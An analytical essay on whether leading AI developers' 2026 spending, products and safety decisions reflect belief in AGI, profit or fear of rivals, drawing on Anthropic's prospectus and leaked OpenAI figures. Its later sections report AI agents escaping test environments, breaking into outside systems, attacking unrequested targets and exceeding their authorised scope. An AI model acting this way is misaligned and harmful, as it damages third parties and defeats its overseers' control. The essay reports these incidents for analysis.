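Anthropic had to publish its accounts as well as its promises, and some of OpenAI's financial results have leaked. Their spending is evidence about their motives wherever companies with different aims would spend differently.

A company that expects AGI within a few years should put most of its compute into research, accept losses and ignore businesses that take a decade to build. One that wants ordinary profit should favour paying customers, wide margins and advertising. A company that mainly fears a rival should match that rival's prices, even at a loss. A company that talks about AGI only to raise money should announce vast spending plans but keep the right to cancel them.

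These predictions overlap because revenue from products pays for the research that produces the next product. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. That reasoning could justify a large research budget even to someone with no interest in AGI.

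### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, but it lost about $8 billion on its operations, according to a leaked draft of its prospectus described in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. It earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all its previous history, and made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June.

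| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6bn | $16.3bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3bn | $8.95bn | $9.9bn |
| Operating loss | $8bn | $0.7bn | $0.6bn |
| Net loss | $42bn | $80.7bn | $23.3bn |
| Part of net loss due to revaluing notes and similar instruments | $34.3bn | $72.4bn | $21.9bn |

Anthropic's operating profit lasted one quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the new loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The company also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

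Anthropic's net losses are very large, but *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that most of them come from an accounting rule. Anthropic raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. In an example with invented numbers, investors lend $10 billion in exchange for a claim on 1% of a company worth $1 trillion. If the company's value doubles, their claim is worth $20 billion, and the company has to record a $10 billion loss even though it has paid nobody anything. This does cost the other shareholders, who will own less of a more valuable company. But the charge grows when Anthropic's value rises, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic is sacrificing money for AGI.

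Anthropic has used very little of the cash it has raised. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion, a difference of $9.4 billion, as the newsletter thezvi points out. Sacra, a research firm, puts the cash generated by Anthropic's operations in the first nine months of 2026 at $6.6 billion.

However, the revenue figures should be discounted somewhat. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. Also, 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules.

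### Two-thirds for research

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the best recent estimate of how a frontier developer divides its compute. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free access to Claude, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, up to 44% went to customers and about half to research and internal use.

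Anthropic's research share of compute rose while its revenue grew fourteenfold, even though, by its own account, customers wanted more compute than it had. Each dollar Anthropic spent serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers might have added several billion dollars of sales within months. A company that wanted only this year's profit would have moved some. Amodei argued in February that raising research from 50% to 70% of compute would do little for the next model. Anthropic was already near the top of that range, so he seems to have valued the next model more than his argument implied.

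Heavy spending on research is the best sign in the accounts that Anthropic cares about something beyond immediate profit, but that something doesn't have to be AGI. The top model keeps its place for about seven weeks, so a company that neglected training to serve customers would soon be selling them a second-rate product. Any company planning two years ahead would also spend heavily on research. "Research" here also includes training the next Claude for sale and staff using the current one to do their jobs.

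Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. By its estimate, most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released models. That spending could include speculative work on AGI, but ordinary commercial research can follow the same pattern, as when a drug company spends most of its research budget on compounds that never reach a pharmacy.

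Anthropic has disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one sample week in July 2026. If that week was typical, and if all of its spending on research and internal compute went to AI research, safety work would have used about $360 million of compute in the first half of the year. Anthropic's prospectus does not include a figure for total safety spending.

The 6% figure shows that Anthropic's compute goes overwhelmingly to making models more capable, which is hard to reconcile with describing the company as mainly a safety laboratory. It does not prove that the mission is a pretence. The figure covers only a week, Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety, and looking for deception in an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. Safety's share of staff or salaries might be quite different.

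### From $450 billion to $895 billion

Reports have put Anthropic's spending commitments at $450 billion, $518 billion and about $800 billion. The figures all come from versions of the prospectus, but they measure different things.

| Total | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | Draft leaked in September | Planned spending on data centres and chips |
| About $450bn | Draft seen by the *Wall Street Journal* | Cloud computing agreements only, over seven to ten years |
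| $782bn to $807bn | Public filing, 26 October | Newspapers' sum of the deals named in the filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4bn | Amended filing, 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |

Anthropic also kept signing and enlarging contracts. Its commitment to Microsoft was $31 billion in the *Journal*'s draft and $44.9 billion in the public filing. Its commitment to Google rose from $111 billion to $114.5 billion and then to about $121 billion.

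The last two totals overlap less than they seem to. The newspapers' $807 billion includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for chips that Google designs and more than $20 billion for chips from AMD. Anthropic leaves both deals out of its $895 billion because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without them, the newspapers' total is about $637 billion, so at least $250 billion of Anthropic's total must come from new deals or ones that the October filing didn't describe. With them, Anthropic's total is more than $1 trillion.

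Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the $895 billion before December 2030. The similarity to the *Journal*'s $450 billion figure is a coincidence.

Anthropic must pay about $70 billion within 12 months. Its sales would roughly match that over a year at the third-quarter pace, and it also has the cash, so the risk of falling short comes later. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's sales would have to grow by half just to cover those five deals, with nothing left for salaries.

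Anthropic's compute orders have grown along with its business. At the end of 2025 it had about $55 billion in minimum purchases and $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun, together around ten times its annualised revenue. The $895 billion is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Amodei warned in February that ordering too much compute could bankrupt the company, but his later orders seem to reflect the customers Anthropic expects more than a sudden conclusion that AGI is close.

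The contracts are evidence that the spending plans aren't just for show. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, is worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it can leave most of its other deals only if the supplier fails to deliver, and it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. A company is unlikely to sign such contracts just to impress investors, though a firm belief that businesses will want more software is reason enough to sign them.

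Suppliers and lenders carry part of the risk. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both rent computing power to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes other deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion. If demand is lower than expected, Broadcom and the lenders will bear some of the loss, so ordering too much computing power is less risky for Anthropic's shareholders than the totals suggest.

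### OpenAI earns less and loses more

OpenAI's recent figures come from leaks and investor briefings, not published audited accounts, and they conflict. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) says a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that the operating loss was $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic. The two companies calculate revenue differently, but that can't explain much of a gap this wide.

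Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue vary more. Blake (2026) writes in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that the figure came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. According to The Paypers (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, so some of the confusion may come from treating a forecast as a result. OpenAI calculates its annualised figure by adding the value of active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so even the $50 billion is not revenue earned over a year. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be $40 billion.

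The growth then stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

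OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be almost $190 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last about three years if it kept using up cash at that rate.

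OpenAI is willing to accept losses, as a believer in AGI would be. But it is also cutting prices to catch up with Anthropic, and a company that only feared losing its market would do the same. We can't tell from the losses alone which explanation is right. Because of them, though, OpenAI depends on investors far more than Anthropic does, so it has more reason to keep those investors thinking about AGI.

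### The companies that build the data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives Amazon's plan as $220 billion, Alphabet's as $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft's as $170 billion and Meta's as $135 billion to $145 billion. Adding these sums to the AI developers' commitments would count many machines twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent from some of these companies.

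The spending has begun to strain company finances. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of operating cash left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Meta had its first quarter of negative cash flow after capital spending since it went public in 2012, and Microsoft was the only one of the four companies that still had cash left.

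Demand for cloud computing can explain most of this spending. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in a year, Microsoft's cloud platform grew 48% and Google's cloud business more than doubled. A company with more cloud customers than it can serve has reason to build data centers, whatever it believes about superintelligence. Meta makes its money from advertising, so cloud demand explains much less of its spending, and Zuckerberg's fear of missing superintelligence may explain more.

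Alphabet also put more AI into Google Search, its best product, to keep up with chatbots. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the popularity of the AI feature has reduced Search's profitability. Managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Alphabet evidently accepted lower margins in the short term because it thought somebody else would replace those links if it didn't.

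### What they choose to sell

Coding tools are the industry's great commercial success of 2026, but they are almost no help in telling companies' motives apart. A company would build a coding tool first whether it wanted to automate AI research or to sell what its customers said they would pay for. Claude Code drove much of Anthropic's growth. Claude also made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

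Renting chips to a competitor reveals more about a company's motives. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity it promised, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, nearly four times what the SpaceX unit containing xAI brought in during the first quarter of 2026. A company determined to reach AGI first would surely keep the chips. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with DeepMind's. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains whichever of them wins. This is sensible for a shareholder, but odd for anyone who thinks humanity's future depends on who wins. SpaceXAI and Google could reply that the rent will pay for more chips of their own.

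Video and companion apps fit the mission worst. In the summer and autumn of 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok a flirtatious cartoon companion, Meta launched a feed of AI-generated videos called Vibes, and OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing such videos. Work on video models can be justified as research, because a model that predicts how a scene will unfold has to learn something about the physical world. OpenAI had described its first Sora model as a step towards simulating that world. A video feed is hard to justify in this way, and a cartoon companion is harder.

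When people complained about Sora, Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital and that "almost all of our research effort" was still going into AGI. He hoped the app would make people smile and help pay for compute. That defence is reasonable if the app makes a profit, but generating video takes a lot of compute, and the chips doing it can't be used for research at the same time.

### Would a company near AGI sell advertisements?

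Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, argued after Sora's release that a company that expected its technology to take over much of the economy soon wouldn't bother selling ads alongside silly videos. OpenAI has since put ads in ChatGPT, though Altman called them "a last resort" in 2024. A company about to own a machine that could do most paid work would have little reason to spend years building an advertising business.

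A company that sells advertising may still believe in AGI, because AGI costs money before it makes any. Advertising profits let the company break even with a lower chance of success, and protect it if AGI comes late. Google has funded DeepMind from advertising for more than a decade, and few people conclude from this that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, doesn't believe in AGI.

The reply works better in principle than at current revenue. ChatGPT's advertising recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, which would cover less than 7% of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026, even if selling the ads cost nothing. Advertising makes sense as a way to pay for AGI only if it grows many times larger, which takes years. Newport's argument therefore counts against anyone who claims to be sure that AGI will arrive next year, but it has little force against someone who thinks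 it might take ten years or who has no idea.

OpenAI's choice to run advertisements has more to do with its customers than with its beliefs. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion use it without paying. Advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them. Anthropic, which has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, gets around 80% of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, mostly businesses. It therefore gives up little revenue by refusing advertisements, and it gains good publicity.

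Sutskever, by contrast, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that only wanted customers would not promise that. But OpenAI had no product in 2019 either, and its critics took this as a sign that AGI was a story for investors. Safe Superintelligence raised money without a product, and by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion.

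Sutskever argued in November 2025 that his company's disadvantage in compute was smaller than it looked, because bigger rivals had to use so much of theirs to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts weaken that argument, since serving customers took at most 27% of its compute. Sutskever also said he might change his company's plan if people would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work, or if superintelligence turned out to be far off, in which case the company's money would have to last longer.

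### Do the customers earn a return?

Product sales can fund AGI only while customers think they are getting their money's worth. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains Anthropic's net revenue retention rate of about 900%. A group of customers that had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was now spending about $900, even after accounting for those who had left. This increase suggests that customers find Claude useful, but some may still be trying it out or may be spending more because they are afraid of falling behind.

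Surveys of profits are less encouraging. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, published that November, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents. Only 39% said AI had affected company-wide operating profit at all. These are managers' own reports, and a modest saving may not show up in a large company's accounts. Still, if agents were already replacing expensive staff one for one, more managers should have noticed an effect on profit.

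Gains are easier to find in a single task. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. They found that the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among novices. It used a model that is now very old.

A gain like that may never reach the employer's profits, because AI can speed up one step of a job while the other steps still limit how much gets finished. If a programmer writes code twice as fast, someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and find a buyer. The employer pays for all the extra code but can sell only the finished software. Both the survey and the study predate the models of 2026, so neither can show how close those models are to doing the work that companies now pay wages for.

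If customers decide that the return is too small, they can cut their spending much faster than the developers can. Some of Anthropic's large customers have agreed to minimum payments, but others pay by usage and can cut their bills by using Claude less. Anthropic would still owe Amazon for computing power until 2036.

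## What the companies did when speed and safety conflicted

In 2026 the leading AI developers had to choose between speed and safety several times. AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments and sometimes broke into real organisations' systems, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. Slowing down afterwards put a company at a serious disadvantage, because its rivals were so close behind. The companies' actions are therefore better evidence of their motives than their statements, especially where a decision required a large sacrifice, didn't depend on anyone else and was hard to undo.

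### A weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as its models become more capable and dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That exception covers most of the situations in which the pledge would have mattered. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause without giving up much, so a pause is a real sacrifice only when a rival is close. Rivals usually are close, since the top model usually keeps its place for about seven weeks. Anthropic could make the change without giving anything up or getting anyone's agreement. It can reasonably argue that a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Still,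 it dropped the pledge when keeping it was likely to require a real sacrifice, which counts against the idea that the mission always comes first.

In June Anthropic offered to support a pause if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic gives up nothing until the others accept, and one refusal is enough to end the offer. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw the company's warnings as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Anthropic said it would spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

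Industry employees took up the idea in a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase for his own proposal in September. The letter is evidence that some staff were worried, but only managers can delay a model.

### Pauses after accidents

In August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

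OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

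OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access for frontier-model training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had said they too had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

Altman and Brockman later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, because the pause lasted eleven days, more than a fifth of the time a top model usually stays on top. But even a company that cared only about profit would stop work when its own software was breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. The companies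 could pause without anyone else's cooperation, and OpenAI resumed work once it judged the problem fixed. These pauses reveal less about the companies' motives than slowing down before an accident would.

### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

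Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two would be useful now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow progress, but it lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises, which matters if a company will be careful only when it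 trusts its rivals to be careful too.

Of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, only Altman made a new commitment in his reply. He agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied no industry-wide slowdown was needed and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

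The two governments that mattered most were hostile to the plan. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported it, but that Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, called "clearly" the best model available. The release was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But under a definition that broad, a company could keep releasing the world's best model and still claim to be pacing itself.

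OpenAI, by contrast, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to sell the model from October, so it had already paid for most of the work and was giving up the income.

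OpenAI's revenue then fell short of its targets, perhaps partly because it had withheld the model, though competition from Opus 5.5 could also explain the shortfall. The decision shows that researchers' warnings could stop a product when a rival had just taken the lead. It doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety above money, because a profit-seeking company might also withhold a model that was likely to break into its customers' systems.

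The next day, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. All the main American rivals signed at once, which is what a company afraid of slowing down alone should want. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies that agreed to police themselves risk no penalty if they don't.

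### What Anthropic did alone

In its October prospectus, Anthropic described pacing as something it would mostly not do alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it would admit evaluators, but that the other measures had to apply across the industry. An investor could therefore expect Anthropic to keep up with its rivals until a law or an agreement slowed everyone.

Anthropic went somewhat further on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a plan for federal legislation and listed the steps Anthropic had already taken. For its next model, the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by then. Lotz (2026), in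 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model during further testing. It moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow, including senior leaders. The company gave up the work these people would otherwise have done to make models more capable, and that loss lasts longer than six weeks because the first group moved indefinitely.

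Some facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so some of the lost time can be recovered. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones, Mythos and Fable. Caution also helps the company hire. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

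Most investors didn't treat the delay as a loss either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic also announced a new result in cryptography that day, so the delay may not have caused the rise.

Rivals kept releasing models. According to a repost in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on one index of coding ability.

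### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research that makes future models more capable. Safety research can go ahead during the wait. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic's own wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

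The length of the wait makes a large difference if each model helps to build the next. However fast the AI becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Developers now take months to train a new generation, so the 14-day wait that Anthropic has accepted alone will barely slow it down. The longer wait, which Anthropic has asked for in a law covering every developer, could slow them all a great deal later, as AI speeds up the research.

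The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had proposed a harsher test in June, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that if the company with the best model wants to slow self-improvement, it should stop using that model to work on frontier AI and let everyone else use it. Howard thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. He was right that Anthropic was then doing the opposite, using its best model for frontier research while restricting others' use of it. Anthropic's 14-day rule meets the first half of his test for two weeks at a time.

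Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a rough measure of its intelligence. OpenAI began publishing its perplexity figures, despite their value to competitors. The rest of the proposal depends on standards shared by all developers. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that there is no agreed measure of when an AI system is too capable, and that governments would have to decide how to enforce any limit.

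| Decision in 2026 | What it cost the company | Who else had to act | Could the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pause pledge (February) | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, by rewriting the policy |
| Anthropic offers to join a pause (June) | Nothing unless others accepted | Developers in several countries | Yes, and one refusal would end it |
| OpenAI pauses training (September) | 11 days of work on its best models | Nobody | Yes, and it resumed on 1 October |
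| Anthropic, then OpenAI, admit evaluators (September) | Some secrecy | Nobody | Yes, but people would notice |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales of a nearly finished product | Nobody | Yes, by releasing it |
| Six companies sign the accord (September) | Auditing and oversight | The other signatories | Yes, since it has no legal force |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks, partly recoverable | Nobody | Only the weeks still to come |
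| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait (November) | Up to two weeks' use of each new frontier model | Nobody | Yes |

Each company took its most expensive safety steps on its own and kept the right to stop. The companies have asked for binding limits only if those limits also bind their rivals. Evaluators have less access than promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators some access but are withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

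### Fear of the technology

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for more than three years before he resigned from Anthropic in September. In a statement quoted by Savage Minds, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but he heard the same people express fear in private.

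Coxon's testimony is direct evidence against the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to raise money, since he said they play it down in public. He also had something to lose, as NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity had vested, giving up shares shortly before the company went public. But he didn't name the people he had heard, and he may have spent most of his time with the most worried ones. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake.

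His account explains why leaders might want a slowdown, but he doesn't think their fear has made them act well. Someone can be terrified of AI and still race to build it if they think others will do so anyway. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### Relief from competition

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) believes the companies are afraid of one another because customers can switch so easily. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change chatbot suppliers with one click. A company that finishes an expensive model therefore can't just collect the profit. Its customers will leave as soon as a rival has a better model, so it has to start building again at once.

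The companies could agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. Doctorow suggests that fear of superintelligence could solve both problems if it led the government to allow such an agreement and protect the companies from Chinese competitors.

He says these companies lose money on every new customer, but that is wrong about Anthropic. Its prospectus, which came out after his column, shows that customers pay far more than the company spends on compute to serve them. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, however. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a truce had let it cut that by a quarter, it would have saved nearly $1.5 billion, about twice its operating loss.

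Amodei's September essay also contains proposals that Doctorow's theory would predict. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal. He wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and measures against distillation. All of these would help Anthropic. They would also be sensible requests from someone who feared AI and thought no company would slow down if it meant losing to China.

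The theory explains what happened in November less well. A company that wanted relief from competition would not give its rivals a six-week head start while it waited for the government to approve a truce, unless it expected the publicity to be worth more than the lost time.

### Protection from lawsuits and regulators

After a year of break-ins, the companies also had legal reasons to look careful. Amodei thinks a developer should be liable when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under that standard, outside evaluators and a record of pausing would strengthen a company's defense in court.

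New laws were also becoming more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority, and his party won the House in November. The company published its five principles for a law less than a month after the election, and may have hoped to write part of that law. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam criticized Amodei's plan on these grounds, arguing that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep others out.

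But Amodei rejected the concessions that a company seeking protection would want most. He wrote that obeying an AI law should not shield a developer from liability, and that in most areas states should be free to pass stricter rules than the federal government's. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leading companies before start-ups. His principles therefore fit this explanation poorly, although a company's lobbyists can work for something different from what its chief executive writes.

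### A limit that nobody will adopt alone

According to the race models, a purely selfish company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a law that slowed both sides, even though it would never slow down alone. Such a company could support regulation without fearing extinction or plotting against its customers. OpenAI described the same difficulty in its November essay, where it complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

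A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either virtue or cynicism. The models predict that companies with almost any motive would make conditional offers like Anthropic's in June. Steps that a company takes alone are harder to explain with these models. OpenAI's decision to withhold an AI model and Anthropic's delay suggest that the companies thought a disaster would hurt them more than the simplest model assumes, or that slowing down hurt them less than they said.

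### What would tell the explanations apart

One test will come in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if security and alignment aren't good enough. If a rival were clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still held off, the delay would be hard to explain except by fear of what it was building. If Anthropic started on schedule, outsiders would learn much less, because it might really have finished the safety work. The evaluators could help by publishing their own view of whether it had.

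Congress could also test the companies' motives by offering them something that only some of those motives would make them want. If Doctorow is right, the companies should be eager for an exemption from antitrust law even if the safety rules attached to it were weak, and should lose interest in strict limits on training if they still had to compete on price. Companies that mainly fear lawsuits should push for a law that lets them use compliance as a defence in court. People who fear the technology should accept strict limits even without an antitrust exemption or a legal defence. The private requests of the companies' lobbyists would be better evidence of these motives than the essays.

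Fear of AI is harder to distinguish from a selfish wish to escape the race, since both lead a company to support a limit that binds everyone. But a company that fears AI should accept a stricter limit than a selfish one, which wants only enough caution to protect its profits and would oppose an indefinite stop even if every rival obeyed it.

Mowshowitz has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei has so far called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason.

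## What market prices and expert surveys imply about the odds

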